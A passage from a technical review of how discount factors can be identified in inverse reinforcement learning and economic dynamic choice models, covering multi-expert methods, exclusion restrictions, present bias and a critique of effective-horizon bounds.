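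The naive program assigns the experts discount factors of 0, 1 and 1 and places all the reward on the final state. An agent with a discount factor of 1 does not mind waiting, and all three of its actions eventually lead to the final state, so they are tied. The program permits ties, as Ng and Russell's original does. The first expert, with a discount factor of 0, strongly prefers the direct route, and this wide margin makes up for the other two experts having none. The solution therefore does not explain why the second and third experts behave differently.

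The repaired program works in two stages. For a given set of distinct discount factors, it first looks for a reward that makes each expert's action strictly better than as many alternatives as possible. It does this by penalising any margin below 1. Multiplying the whole reward by a large enough number raises every positive margin above 1, so only ties are still penalised. If two experts cannot be told apart in any state, the program rejects that set of discount factors. Otherwise, the second stage maximises the smallest margin among the comparisons that are not tied, with the usual penalty on large rewards. Because the program maximises the smallest margin instead of the sum, a wide margin for one expert can no longer make up for a tie elsewhere.

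The second method is for soft-optimal experts and builds on maximum causal entropy IRL. When the discount factor is known and the reward is a weighted sum of features, analysts usually solve the maximum causal entropy problem by maximising a likelihood instead. This works because the two problems are duals with the same optimal value, a property called strong duality. Yao and colleagues prove that strong duality fails when the discount factors are unknown, because the constraints then multiply an unknown discount factor by unknown visit frequencies and the problem is no longer convex. They also show that the discount factors and reward with the highest likelihood may not reproduce the experts' policies.

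This failure comes from the particular likelihood, which weights the choice at step t by γᵗ:

Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so a lower γ raises the total even if the predictions get no better. If an expert picks evenly between two actions at every step and the model predicts this correctly, the total is −6.9 at γ = 0.9 and −1.4 at γ = 0.5. An ordinary likelihood does not have this flaw because it gives every observed choice the same weight. With unlimited data, it is highest when the predicted probabilities match the observed ones, though several sets of discount factors may achieve that.

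The linear program and the entropy method both search on two levels. The inner level holds the discount factors fixed and finds the best reward, which is a standard problem. The outer level tries different discount factors. Trying every combination of 100 values for three experts would mean solving the inner problem a million times, so Yao and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation, which chooses the next values to try using a statistical model of the scores so far. It converged within 100 rounds for the linear program and within 50 for the entropy method.

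For soft-optimal experts, there is also an exact test of whether any reward fits a given set of discount factors. Once the discount factors are fixed, the soft-optimal equations are linear in the reward and the value functions. With N experts, J states and K actions, they form a system Φx = b, where x lists the shared reward and the N value functions, and b contains the logarithms of the choice probabilities. There are NJK equations for (N + 1)J unknowns. Yao and colleagues' Proposition 2 gives two results:

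- if rank(Φ|b) > rank(Φ), the equations contradict each other and no reward fits;
- if rank(Φ|b) = rank(Φ) = (N + 1)J − 1, exactly one reward fits, up to a constant.

The proposition applies to one set of discount factors at a time. It doesn't establish when only the true set passes, and Yao and colleagues leave for future work the question of when the reward is identified.

### Results in three small domains

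Besides the toy domain, Yao and colleagues used two small grids. In one, a prize of 2 is close by and a prize of 20 is further away. In the other, the route to a prize of 20 runs along a cliff. Each domain had three experts.

They applied the rank test to every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01. In all three domains, only the true combination admitted a reward. When they removed one expert from the toy domain, every pair of different discount factors admitted exactly one reward. About 40 per cent of these rewards generalised poorly. Planning with them in altered versions of the domain lost, on average, more than half of the achievable value.

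The toy result with three experts is weaker evidence than it looks. The experts have a real choice only in the starting state, so each policy provides two numbers. Two experts provide four, which the four unknown rewards can match whatever the discount factors are. Three experts provide six, so fitting the four rewards leaves at most two conditions on the three discount factors. A curve of combinations should therefore fit, but an exact test at points 0.01 apart will almost always find only the true combination, because it was one of the points tested. The grid environments are better evidence because experts choose in many states.

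The rank test also used the experts' exact policies. The two fitting methods cover cases where the match only has to be approximate or, in the linear program, where experts always take the best action and so reveal less about the reward.

| Domain | Method | True discount factors | Learned discount factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | Linear program | 0–0.43, 0.43–0.87, 0.87–1 | 0, 0.35, 1 |
| Toy | Entropy | 0.3, 0.5, 0.95 | 0.53, 0.82, 0.98 |
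| Two prizes | Linear program | 0–0.2, 0.2–0.68, 0.87–1 | 0.38, 0.74, 1 |
| Two prizes | Entropy | 0 or 0.1 (the paper gives both), 0.45, 0.9 | 0.30, 0.62, 0.98 |
| Cliff | Linear program | 0.06–0.28, 0.28–0.52, 0.52–0.95 | 0.04, 0.44, 0.84 |
| Cliff | Entropy | 0, 0.2, 0.52 | 0, 0.31, 0.55 |

For the linear program, each true discount factor is given as a range because an expert who always takes the best action behaves the same way throughout that range. In each domain, at least one learned discount factor fell outside its range. Both methods ranked the experts correctly by patience every time, but neither reliably recovered their discount factors.

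Eight of the entropy method's nine estimates of the discount factor are too high, and the ninth is exact. This is probably because the outer search selects, from the combinations that fit within the tolerance, the one with the most discounted entropy, and a higher discount factor gives more weight to the entropy of later choices. An analyst who used these estimates would tend to overestimate the experts' patience.

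Even so, most of the learned rewards were useful. Yao and colleagues planned with each one in 100 random variations of its domain, with new transition probabilities and discount factors, and compared the results with planning on the true reward. The average loss was 4 per cent or less in five of the six cases. The entropy method lost 21 per cent in the toy domain because it got the starting state's reward wrong. A failed move is worth r(s₀) + γV(s₀) to an expert, so an error in r(s₀) can partly cancel an error in the discount factor γ.

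### If the agents want different things

The methods assume that the agents share a reward, but an analyst is often trying to find out whether people who behave differently want the same thing. Two agents could be equally patient, with γ = 0.95, but value the far prize at 0.78 and 3. Their choices would reveal the same two gaps as in the example that opened this section. An analyst who assumes a shared reward would again conclude that the far prize is worth between 2.49 and 3.46 to both, and would wrongly infer a discount factor between about 0.35 and 0.56 for the agent who values it at 0.78.

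Assuming a shared reward makes a difference in preferences look like a difference in foresight, which is the reverse of the mistake that comes from assuming a shared discount factor. A physician who weans patients off a ventilator quickly may be focusing on the short term, as Yao and colleagues suppose, but may also worry more than other physicians about the harm of keeping patients on it.

Yao and colleagues describe assuming a shared reward as a first step towards understanding unknown discount factors, and leave the case where both rewards and discount factors vary to future work. If rewards can vary between agents without limit, observing more agents does not help, because the proof that one agent's choices cannot identify its discount factor then applies to each agent separately.

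Having more equations than unknowns offers some protection against wrongly assuming a shared reward, because agents with different rewards will usually fail to fit any single one. But a failure to fit does not show which assumption was wrong. The agents might have different rewards, temperatures or beliefs, or they might limit their planning by depth instead of discounting. With real data, the analyst must also accept approximate fits, so a modest difference in rewards could be mistaken for a difference in discount factors. Assuming a shared reward is safest when someone else sets the goal, as in a game, but then the analyst already knows most of the reward.

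*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines data from demonstrators of uneven skill who share a reward and a known discount factor. The analyst specifies how far each demonstrator's behaviour may fall short of optimal, and keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set of rewards but never enlarge it. The method needs no model of why a demonstrator falls short, so in principle it could treat short-sightedness like any other imperfection.

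The difficulty is choosing the limits. In the two-prize example, the impatient agent takes the near prize so often that it loses about 1.16, measured with a discount factor of 0.95. An analyst who sets the limit at 1.16 concludes that the far prize is worth at most 3, while one who sets it at 2 concludes that the far prize is worth at most 4.3. To choose the right limit, the analyst would already have to know how much the far prize is worth.

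An analyst can also take a position between identical and unrelated rewards by assuming that agents or tasks differ in only a few ways. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pools demonstrations from many tasks by assuming that the logarithms of their policies are all combinations of a small number of basis functions. A similar assumption might replace that of a fully shared reward when discount factors are unknown. But changing the discount factor also changes the logarithm of the policy, so one of those few differences could be a difference in foresight, and the analyst would still need a way to tell which one.

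## Changing the future while the present stays the same

An analyst who cannot assume that different agents want the same things can compare one agent's choices across situations. Economists look for two situations in which an action brings the same immediate reward but leads to a different future. If the agent chooses differently in the two, its expectations about the future must be the cause, and the size of the change shows how much weight it gives to the future. The assumption that the immediate reward stays the same is called the exclusion restriction.

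Abbring and Daljord take an example from work by Finkelstein and colleagues on drug insurance under Medicare, the American health programme for older people. Patients paid 25 per cent of their drug costs while their spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and the full cost from there up to $5,726. Late in the year, a patient who has spent $2,400 pays the same for a prescription as one who has spent $600, but will soon face the full price. A patient who looks ahead will cut back before reaching $2,510, while one who doesn't will carry on until the price jumps. The exclusion restriction is that the prescription is worth the same to the patient at both levels of spending.

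### Moving the far prize

The same idea applies to the impatient agent from the two-prize example (γ = 0.5, λ = 0.25), which took the near prize 78 per cent of the time when the far one was four steps away. Suppose the analyst also watches the agent choose when both prizes are one step away. The exclusion restriction is that moving a prize changes only when it arrives, so its worth stays the same and the agent neither likes nor dislikes the walk.

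With both prizes one step away, the agent takes the one worth 3 about 98 per cent of the time, which reveals a gap of 1 in its favour. The analyst now has two equations for γ̂ and r̂, the inferred worth of the far prize:

γ̂ − γ̂⁴r̂ = 0.3125

γ̂r̂ − γ̂ = 1

The second gives r̂ = 1 + 1/γ̂. Substituting this into the first leaves γ̂ as the only unknown:

γ̂ − γ̂³ − γ̂⁴ = 0.3125

This equation has two solutions between 0 and 1. The true one is γ̂ = 0.5, with a far prize worth 3, and the other is γ̂ ≈ 0.409, with a far prize worth about 3.45. As γ̂ rises, both prizes become more valuable in advance. The near prize gains more until γ̂ reaches about 0.46, and the far prize gains more after that. The left side therefore rises to a peak of about 0.318 and then falls, so it equals 0.3125 once on each side of the peak.

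A third setting, with the far prize two steps away, separates the two answers.

| Distances of the near and far prizes | Share taking the near prize if γ = 0.5 and the far prize is worth 3 | Share if γ ≈ 0.409 and it is worth about 3.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 steps | 78% | 78% |
| 1 and 1 step | 2% | 2% |
| 1 and 2 steps | 27% | 34% |

The last two settings would have been enough on their own. When the far prize is two steps away, the gap in its favour is γ̂²r̂ − γ̂, and substituting r̂ = 1 + 1/γ̂ reduces this to γ̂². The observed gap is 0.25, so γ̂ is 0.5. The original setting adds very little, because every discount factor between 0.41 and 0.5 predicts a share between 77.7 and 78.1 per cent there. An analyst would need tens of thousands of choices to detect such a small difference, but only a few hundred to tell 27 per cent from 34 per cent.

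The ambiguity depends on the agent. The patient agent (γ = 0.95) prefers the prize worth 3 in the first two settings, and only one discount factor fits its choices.

Sometimes no discount factor can explain an agent's choices in both settings. Ada, who plans only three steps, takes the near prize 98 per cent of the time at the original distances, but almost always takes the one worth 3 when both prizes are one step away. The second setting therefore shows that she values the far prize and that discounting is the wrong model of her foresight.

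### Magnac and Thesmar's condition

In the example, the analyst knew what one prize was worth and that nothing else carried a reward. Usually the analyst knows much less. Suppose only that a reference action a₀ has a reward of zero in every state. For any other action a, a soft-optimal agent's choices then satisfy

λ log [π(a|s)/π(a₀|s)] = r(s,a) + γ(E[V(s′)|s,a] − E[V(s′)|s,a₀])

The analyst observes the left side and wants to find γ without knowing r or V. As before, the reference action gives an equation for V:

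V(s) = m(s) + γE[V(s′)|s,a₀], where m(s) = −λ log π(a₀|s)

The term m(s) is the agent's gain from choosing freely in state s instead of having to take a₀. It is large where the agent rarely takes a₀, and the analyst can compute it from the choice frequencies.

Now take two states, s₁ and s₂. Let R be the amount by which the left side of the first equation is larger in s₁ than in s₂. This is the agent's response to the change of state. For any function f of the next state, let

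D(f) = (E[f|s₁,a] − E[f|s₁,a₀]) − (E[f|s₂,a] − E[f|s₂,a₀])

D(f) measures how much more choosing a over a₀ changes the expected value of f in s₁ than in s₂.

Magnac and Thesmar's Proposition 4 splits the value of the next state into m(s′) and the value of taking a₀ there. They combine the second part with the current reward and call the total the "current value" of action a. If this current value is the same in s₁ and s₂, it drops out when the analyst subtracts one state's equation from the other's, leaving

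R = γD(m)

The discount factor is then the agent's response divided by the change in its future prospects. The method works only if D(m) is nonzero, which the analyst can check in the data.

It is much harder to check that the current value is the same in both states. The current value compares two plans. In one, the agent takes a now and a₀ at the next step. In the other, it takes a₀ at both steps. After that, it chooses freely in both plans. Abbring and Daljord object that this comparison doesn't match the choices economists usually study, and that few natural events would change D(m) without also changing the current value. The current value also depends on γ and on future rewards, so the analyst would have to judge the things the method is supposed to reveal.

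Researchers often cite Proposition 4 to support a simpler assumption that it doesn't cover, namely that some variable has no effect on the current reward. Bayer and colleagues made this assumption in a study of where people choose to live. They argued that a neighbourhood's past amenities help to predict its future ones but do not affect what it is like to live there now.

### A restriction on the current reward

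Abbring and Daljord work out what follows from the simpler assumption, r(s₁,a) = r(s₂,a). The current reward now cancels between the two states, but the whole of V remains. To remove it, they apply the equation for V to itself repeatedly:

V = m + γP₀m + γ²P₀²m + …

Here P₀ⁿm is the expected value of m after n steps of taking a₀. Putting this into the difference between the two states gives their moment condition:

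R = γ[D(m) + γD(P₀m) + γ²D(P₀²m) + …]

Everything except γ comes from the data. Both sides are proportional to the temperature λ, so the analyst does not need to know it. Once γ is known, the reward function follows from the same equations as before.

Magnac and Thesmar's formula keeps only the first term. The further terms make the right side a curve in γ instead of a straight line, and a curve can take the same value at more than one γ. An agent may respond weakly because it cares little about a large change in its prospects or because it cares a lot about a small one, and the size of the change itself depends on γ. Abbring and Daljord prove that a single restriction generally leaves a finite set of discount factors, provided that values arbitrarily close to 1 are excluded and that R and D(m) are not both zero. This contradicted a common belief among applied economists that such a restriction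 would give a single discount factor.

The remaining discount factors can be far apart. In one of their numerical examples, with three states and two actions, the agent takes action a 50 per cent of the time in one state and 49 per cent in another. Discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit perfectly. At 0.95, a reward ten steps away keeps 60 per cent of its weight, and at 0.34 it keeps almost none. Magnac and Thesmar's assumption would give 0.31 on the same data.

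*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) later showed that there are never more answers than states. Hao and colleagues lower this limit by one, because γ = 1 always solves the polynomial form of the equation but the model rules that value out. The example with three states therefore has the maximum of two answers. In a problem with hundreds of states, the limit is too loose to help much.

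### When one restriction gives one answer

The later terms disappear if taking a₀ erases the effects of earlier choices. This happens in optimal stopping problems, where the agent decides when to end something permanently, such as a firm's presence in a market. Once the firm has left, its earlier decisions no longer matter, so D(P₀m) and all the terms after it are zero. The moment condition then reduces to R = γD(m), which has one solution.

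The same is true when a₀ returns the agent to a fixed starting point. In a 1987 study by Rust, a fleet manager named Harold Zurcher decides each month whether to replace a bus engine, which resets its mileage to zero. A single exclusion restriction would identify Zurcher's discount factor, but it would require that a bus cost the same to run at two different mileages, which Abbring and Daljord themselves call questionable.

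If the effects of the first choice last longer but vanish after ρ steps of taking a₀, there are at most ρ answers. There is also one answer if the final day is known and an action's reward is the same on the last two days.

Past choices must still matter to some extent. If a firm could enter and leave a market at no cost, it would consider only today's profit, however patient it was, and we could not learn anything about γ from its choices.

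A single discount factor can also fit when the effects never vanish. Abbring and Daljord simplify a model of women's employment in which a worker is a novice, a learner or seasoned. Working raises her experience by one level with probability 0.75, and taking time off lowers it with probability 0.5. Work has a reward of −0.5 for novices and learners and 0.5 for seasoned workers, and γ is 0.8. Learners work 56 per cent of the time and novices 44 per cent, although the reward for working is the same for both. Learners have more to gain from working, because they may soon be seasoned, and more to lose from time off. In this model every term in the series has the same sign, so the right side rises steadily with γ and only 0.8 fits. Magnac and Thesmar's formula would give a discount factor of about 2, because it leaves out how a worker's experience affects the value of taking time off later.

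### Several restrictions and limited data

A variable that does not affect the current reward usually supplies several restrictions, one for each pair of states that differ only in that variable. If all the restrictions hold, the agent's discount factor solves all the resulting equations, and any false solutions will probably differ between equations. In another of Abbring and Daljord's examples, one restriction allows discount factors of 0.17 and 0.90, and a second allows 0.07 and 0.90, so only 0.90 satisfies both.

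This works less well with real samples. Abbring and Daljord added so little noise to the choice probabilities that none of them changed when rounded to two decimal places. The first restriction then gave discount factors of 0.16 and 0.91, and the second gave 0.25 and 0.68. No value satisfied both restrictions, and the closest agreement seemed to be at the low end, far from the true value. They recommend reporting every discount factor that fits the data well enough, which in this case means 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.79 to 0.91.

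### Separating impatience from present bias

An agent may be present-biased as well as impatient. Abbring and colleagues model this with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a simpler variant of hyperbolic discounting. A reward now has a weight of 1, and a reward t steps away has a weight of βδᵗ. The factor δ is ordinary discounting, and a β below 1 further reduces the weight of every future reward. They assume the agent is sophisticated, meaning that it anticipates its own future present bias.

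When both β and δ are unknown, the analyst needs at least two restrictions and at least three periods of data. In period 2 of a three-period problem, the only future reward is one step away and has a weight of βδ, so a restriction on that period's rewards identifies only the product. Adding a restriction in period 1 lets the analyst separate β from δ, because in that period the agent discounts period 3 relative to period 2 by δ alone. In longer problems, several pairs of β and δ can satisfy both restrictions, up to the square of the number of states when the task never ends.

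In practice, β and δ are hard to separate. Abbring and colleagues found in simulations that the product βδ can be estimated precisely, but β and δ individually cannot, because they play almost interchangeable roles in the equations. The analyst would learn how strongly an agent favours the present, but not whether it would make the same choice if asked in advance. A helper needs to know the latter to decide whether to respect the agent's impatience.

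They suggest looking directly for preference reversals, like that of the person choosing between $100 and $110. Another sign of present bias is a willingness to give up future options, for example by locking savings away. A reversal is evidence of present bias only if the rewards are stable, since someone might need cash more urgently today than in a month.

### Assuming a shape instead of an equality

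Hao and colleagues replace the strong assumption that two rewards are exactly equal with weaker ones that economic theory often supports, such as that profits rise with prices, that each extra unit brings a smaller gain, or that costs grow in proportion to size. Once the reference action's reward is fixed, each discount factor implies one reward function, so the analyst can compute that function for every γ̂ and discard the values of γ̂ whose function violates the assumptions. Equalities, such as proportional costs, typically leave a few values of γ̂, while inequalities leave ranges. In a simulated market where firms had a discount factor of 0.95, inequalities alone narrowed γ̂ to between 0.939 and 0.972. Some of these assumptions can identify the discount factor even when the reference action's reward is unknown.

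Hao and colleagues applied their method to Story County, Iowa, using satellite records of 583,390 small squares of land that grew either corn or soybeans every year. Soybeans add nitrogen to the soil, so a farmer who plants corn two years running earns more now but gets smaller harvests later. They used the planting patterns to sort the fields into three latent types. About half the fields almost never had corn twice in a row, and about a sixth usually did. The remaining third, the "partial rotators", fell in between.

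Besides fixing the soybean payoff at zero, the main assumption is that the payoff from planting corn after corn doesn't fall as market conditions become more favourable to corn. For the partial rotators, this gives the range of 0.681 to 0.848 mentioned earlier.

Both limits come from small changes in behaviour. These farmers repeated corn 38.5 per cent of the time when the market for corn was poor, 43.1 per cent when it was middling and 41.6 per cent when it was good. The lower limit comes from the slight fall between middling and good markets. If the farmers cared only about this year, the fall would mean that corn paid less in a good market than in a middling one, which the assumption rules out. Farmers who look ahead have another reason to plant less corn, because repeating it loses more future value when the market is good. They must care enough about that loss to explain the fall. The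 upper limit comes from the rise between poor and middling markets, where the loss shrinks. If the farmers cared too much about the future, the smaller loss would more than explain the rise, and corn would have to pay less in a middling market than in a poor one, which the assumption also rules out.

The estimate is sensitive to how the data are processed. Two other ways of grouping the fields gave ranges of 0 to 0.954 and 0 to 0.771 for the partial rotators, and the first includes some of the values that economists usually assume. The probabilities of moving between market conditions rest on only 16 yearly changes, which Hao and colleagues smoothed statistically. Without the smoothing, the range was 0.459 to 0.629, which doesn't overlap with the original range. They also report no confidence intervals. For the fields that almost never repeated corn, no discount factor satisfied the assumption,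 which Hao and colleagues attribute to the assumption being wrong for that group.

The results suggest that some farmers give the future less weight than economists usually assume, but don't establish how much less. A low estimate of that weight doesn't necessarily mean a farmer is impatient. A farmer who might lose the lease next year has less reason to improve the soil, and in a model that leaves out this risk, its effect will appear as discounting.

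### When the present changes too

The bias from a false exclusion restriction is easiest to see where the moment condition has one term. Suppose the current reward of action a is in fact higher in s₁ than in s₂ by an amount d. The response is then R = d + γD(m), and the analyst infers

γ̂ = γ + d/D(m)

This can happen when news about the future is itself pleasant. Suppose someone with γ = 0.5 is saving for a holiday and learns that the hotel will be better than expected, so that D(m) is 1 higher than it would be without the news. If the news also makes saving immediately more enjoyable, by 0.3, the analyst infers a discount factor of 0.8, mistaking the person's pleasure in looking forward to the holiday for patience.

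If saving became more enjoyable by 0.6, the inferred discount factor would be 1.1. That is outside the permitted range, so the analyst would know an assumption had failed. Abbring and Daljord stress that there is no such warning when the inferred discount factor is plausible. Some reward function then fits the choices and satisfies the false restriction, so the analyst has to defend the restriction on other grounds.

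News that is equally pleasant whatever the person does causes no such bias, provided that their actions do not affect what they hear later. The pleasure then adds the same amount to the value of both actions and cancels out. The problem arises when only one action brings the pleasure, as may be the case in the fuel loyalty scheme that Rossi studied. Customers bought fuel more often as they came closer to a reward. Rossi treated this as evidence about discounting, assuming that the immediate appeal of a purchase is the same at any points total below the threshold. But some customers may enjoy seeing their total approach the threshold.

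A weaker restriction can sometimes work when the simple exclusion restriction is false. Hao and colleagues show that it may be enough for two influences on the reward not to interact. For example, if good news makes saving more pleasant by the same amount on weekdays and at weekends, the news doesn't change the difference between weekday and weekend rewards. Restrictions on that difference can then still help to identify γ.

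The two groups an analyst compares may also differ in ways the data do not show. Medicare patients close to the spending limit have already needed more drugs than others, so they may be sicker and value the next prescription more. They would then cut back less than the price change alone would suggest, and appear more short-sighted than they are.

All these methods also assume that the agent knows how its future has changed. In the one-term case, an agent that notices only half of the change will seem to have half its true discount factor. This may explain a surprisingly low discount factor estimated from margarine purchases. Abbring and colleagues describe earlier work by Daljord and others, who assumed that the prices of rival brands do not affect how much a household enjoys the brand it buys. Those prices still matter for the future, because buying a brand makes a household more attached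 to it. The estimated discount factor was 0.41 per week, so a benefit four weeks away would keep less than 3 per cent of its weight. It seems more likely that shoppers don't forecast margarine prices than that they care so little about next month.

### Designing an IRL experiment

An experimenter can avoid some of these problems by controlling the environment. In a maze, they can change what lies beyond the first few squares while keeping the first move, its immediate payoff and the surrounding squares the same. The change has to make one route better relative to another. If it improves every route equally, D(m) is zero and even a very patient agent has no reason to respond.

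Participants also need to know about the change, but how they learn of it can alter the foresight the experiment is meant to measure. Telling Ada that a valuable prize lies at the end of the left-hand path would do her planning for her. Showing her a map would give her the same information but leave her to work out the route. A short quiz afterwards could check that participants had understood the map.

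The researcher could test whether news affects the present directly by including rounds in which the announcement is just as pleasant but both routes lead to the same improved outcome. If participants still change their choices, the restriction is false. This test could miss a pleasure that people feel only when working towards a prize they might otherwise lose.

The choice of distance also matters. In the two-prize example, moving the far prize from one step away to two was much more informative than placing it four steps away, because the agent gave so little weight to rewards that late. Longer delays are needed for a very patient agent, since one extra step would barely affect its choices. Varying the distance also helps distinguish discounting from limited depth. An agent that discounts should respond less and less as a change moves further away, whereas Ada would stop responding abruptly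 after the third step.

Schneider (2020), in *Identification of Time Preferences in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, proposes a design that gives a single discount factor whenever its conditions hold. The researcher changes the probability that an option will be unavailable at the next step and leaves the rewards and transitions unchanged. They can easily calculate the resulting loss from choices made when every option is available. If q is the probability that the agent then picks one of the options that would remain, losing the others reduces its value by −λ log q. Everything after the next step cancels, so the response is γ times the change in probability times the expected loss.

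Suppose the agent takes each of two corridors half the time, and each leads to a room with two doors that it uses equally often. The researcher announces that one door at the end of the left-hand corridor will be locked. An agent with γ = 0.5 will then choose the left-hand corridor 41 per cent of the time, and one with γ = 0.95 will choose it 34 per cent. Schneider suggests that similar variation occurs naturally when products go out of stock or when unemployed people have to wait for a job offer.

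However, the locked door tests foresight only one step ahead. Ada would respond to it much as a patient agent with unlimited foresight would. To find out how far ahead she plans, the researcher would also have to announce locks further along the route and see which ones she ignores.

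## Choosing the horizon that predicts best

An analyst who cannot change the agent's situation and has only a record of its choices must still choose γ̂. A common method in machine learning is cross-validation, which fits a model to part of the data under each candidate setting, predicts the rest, and keeps the setting that predicts best. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) apply this method to the discount factor. They call the horizon used to fit the model the "effective horizon" and find that one shorter than the agent's own often gives better predictions.

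With limited data, some values of γ̂ predict better than others, but the best one may not be the agent's own. Suppose the analyst watches the impatient agent from the two-prize example (γ = 0.5) choose at the original distances and wants to predict what it will do when both prizes are one step away. The inferred worth of the far prize is again (γ̂ − g)/γ̂⁴. A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the gap g, and dividing by γ̂⁴ multiplies the error by 16 at γ̂ = 0.5 but only by about 4 at γ̂ = 0.7. A higher γ̂ therefore gives a steadier estimate but adds some bias.

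The γ̂ that minimises the expected squared error in the predicted gap is roughly 0.64 after 20 observed choices and about 0.51 after 2,000, although the agent's patience is the same in both cases. The best effective horizon here is longer than the agent's, whereas Xu and colleagues found it to be shorter, so whether it is longer or shorter depends on the problem.

### Why a shorter horizon might help

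The argument for shorter horizons comes from ordinary planning, where the reward is known. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies a planner that has to estimate the transition probabilities from a few samples. If it looks far ahead, it may choose a plan that looks good only because of an error in its model. A lower discount factor shortens the horizon, so the planner relies less on the model. In random problems with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99, planning with a lower discount factor could earn more reward, even when that reward was discounted at 0.99. The best discount factor for planning tended to rise as the planner got more data.

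Xu and colleagues carry this argument over to IRL, where the transitions are known and the reward is not. Their expert always takes the best action for its reward and discount factor γ. The analyst sees N of its state–action pairs, infers a reward using γ̂, and computes the best policy for that reward and that γ̂. The loss is the value given up by following this policy instead of the expert's, measured with the true reward and the true γ, from whichever starting state makes it largest. Their main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is no more than the sum of two errors:

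estimation error = (2R_max/(1 − γ̂)²) × √(log(JM/2δ)/2N)

planning error = R_max(γ − γ̂)/((1 − γ)(1 − γ̂))

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, J is the number of states, and M is the number of policies that can be optimal when the discount factor is γ̂.

The estimation error comes from seeing only part of the expert's behaviour. It shrinks as N grows and increases with γ̂, partly because mistakes in the reward add up over a longer future. Xu and colleagues also argue that a higher γ̂ increases M, and that a learner with more policies to choose from is more likely to overfit the sample. The planning error comes from looking less far ahead than the expert, and it disappears when γ̂ = γ. Since the estimation error rises with γ̂ and the planning error falls, their sum can be lowest at an intermediate γ̂.

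### How much the bound can show

With the values used in the experiments, the bound is too loose to guarantee much. If γ is 0.99 and γ̂ is 0.9, the planning error term alone is 90 times R_max. Rewards lie between 0 and R_max, so no policy can lose more than 100 times R_max.

For γ = 0.99, the planning error simplifies to R_max(100 − 1/(1 − γ̂)). If we treat the logarithm in the estimation error as constant, a little calculus shows that at an intermediate minimum the whole bound equals

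R_max(100 − 1/(2(1 − γ̂)))

This is 95 times R_max when the best γ̂ is 0.9, and more than 50 times R_max for any best γ̂ below 0.99. So whenever a shortened horizon is best under the bound, the bound still allows a loss of more than half the maximum.

With 100 states, 95 per cent confidence and M as low as 1, the analyst would also need about 5,500 observations, or 55 per state, for the minimum to reach even 0.9. The expert takes the same action every time it visits a state, so an analyst with that much data would almost certainly know its whole policy and could simply copy it.

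Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar mismatch with the bound of Jiang and colleagues, which has nearly the same form. By that bound, the full discount factor of 0.99 was best for random ten-state problems only with more than 900,000 samples of each transition. In simulations of the problems, intermediate discount factors did best with between 5 and 50 trajectories of ten steps each. A shorter horizon can therefore help in planning, but the bound is a poor guide to when it does, because the γ̂ that minimises an upper limit on the loss need not minimise the loss itself.

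A further problem in IRL is that the planning error is calculated for a reward that stays the same when γ̂ changes. This holds for a planner with a known reward. If the only reward is at a distant goal, such a planner can hardly use a low discount factor, as *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) points out. But an IRL method fits a new reward for each γ̂, and it can place rewards along the way to make up for the shorter horizon. With complete data and unrestricted rewards, it can reproduce the expert's policy at γ̂ = 0.9 with no loss, although the bound allows a loss of up to 90.

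The proof also has gaps. Xu and colleagues assume that changing one observation can change the error in the inferred reward by as much as R_max/(1 − γ̂). In the appendix they derive a bound on that error that grows with √N, but in the theorem they use one that shrinks with √N. They also invert a matrix with a row for every state–action pair and a column for every state, which has no inverse when there is more than one action. If that step were valid, the expert's true reward would explain its behaviour at any γ̂. It doesn't in the two-prize example, where the agent prefers the near prize, worth 1, at γ = 0.5 and the far prize, worth 3, at γ = 0.95.

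### How many policies are possible at γ̂ = 0?

The claim about overfitting depends on M increasing with γ̂. Xu and colleagues state that M is 1 when γ̂ is 0 and can approach the number of all possible policies as γ̂ approaches 1. In their Definition 3.1, M is the number of policies that are optimal for at least one reward function that gives exactly one action in each state the highest immediate reward.

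As written, this condition does not make M equal to 1, because different reward functions in the class can favour different actions. The reward in Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair satisfies the condition, and it can make any policy optimal at γ̂ = 0. In a world with 100 states and nine actions, M is therefore 9¹⁰⁰ at γ̂ = 0. This is the total number of policies, so M can't increase from there.

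M equals 1 only if all the reward functions in the class agree on the best immediate action in every state. The proof seems to assume this. But then the analyst would need to know which immediate action the agent prefers in each state before seeing any of its behaviour, which is a large part of what IRL is meant to find out.

Jiang and colleagues avoid the problem by holding one known reward fixed and counting the policies that become optimal as the transitions vary. They note that if the reward could vary too, every policy could be optimal at every discount factor. Xu and colleagues say in a footnote that they restrict the rewards for this reason, but the restriction they state is too weak.

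A shorter horizon could still reduce overfitting in some other way. An algorithm uses a rule to choose among the rewards that fit, and how well its choice guesses about unobserved states may depend on γ̂. Explaining that would require analyzing the particular algorithm. Xu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the error of a single chosen reward may differ from the bound, which applies to the whole set of rewards that fit.

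### The gridworld experiments

Xu and colleagues tested their prediction on four kinds of simulated grid. Two had a reward of 1 at goal squares and 0 elsewhere. The simple version had four goals among 100 squares, and the hard one had six among 225. The other two, called objectworlds, had 100 squares each and a reward that depended on coloured objects, linearly in one and nonlinearly in the other. The agent had nine actions and moved at random 10 per cent of the time. The expert's discount factor was always 0.99.

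For each of ten random grids of each kind, they drew 20 candidate values of γ̂ between 0 and 0.99. For each candidate, they fitted a reward to 80 per cent of the expert's state–action pairs with a version of Ng and Russell's linear program, then counted the states in the remaining 20 per cent where the resulting policy chose a different action from the expert. They selected the γ̂ with the fewest errors. They also ran a version with maximum-entropy IRL, where the horizon was measured in steps and the expert's horizon was 20.

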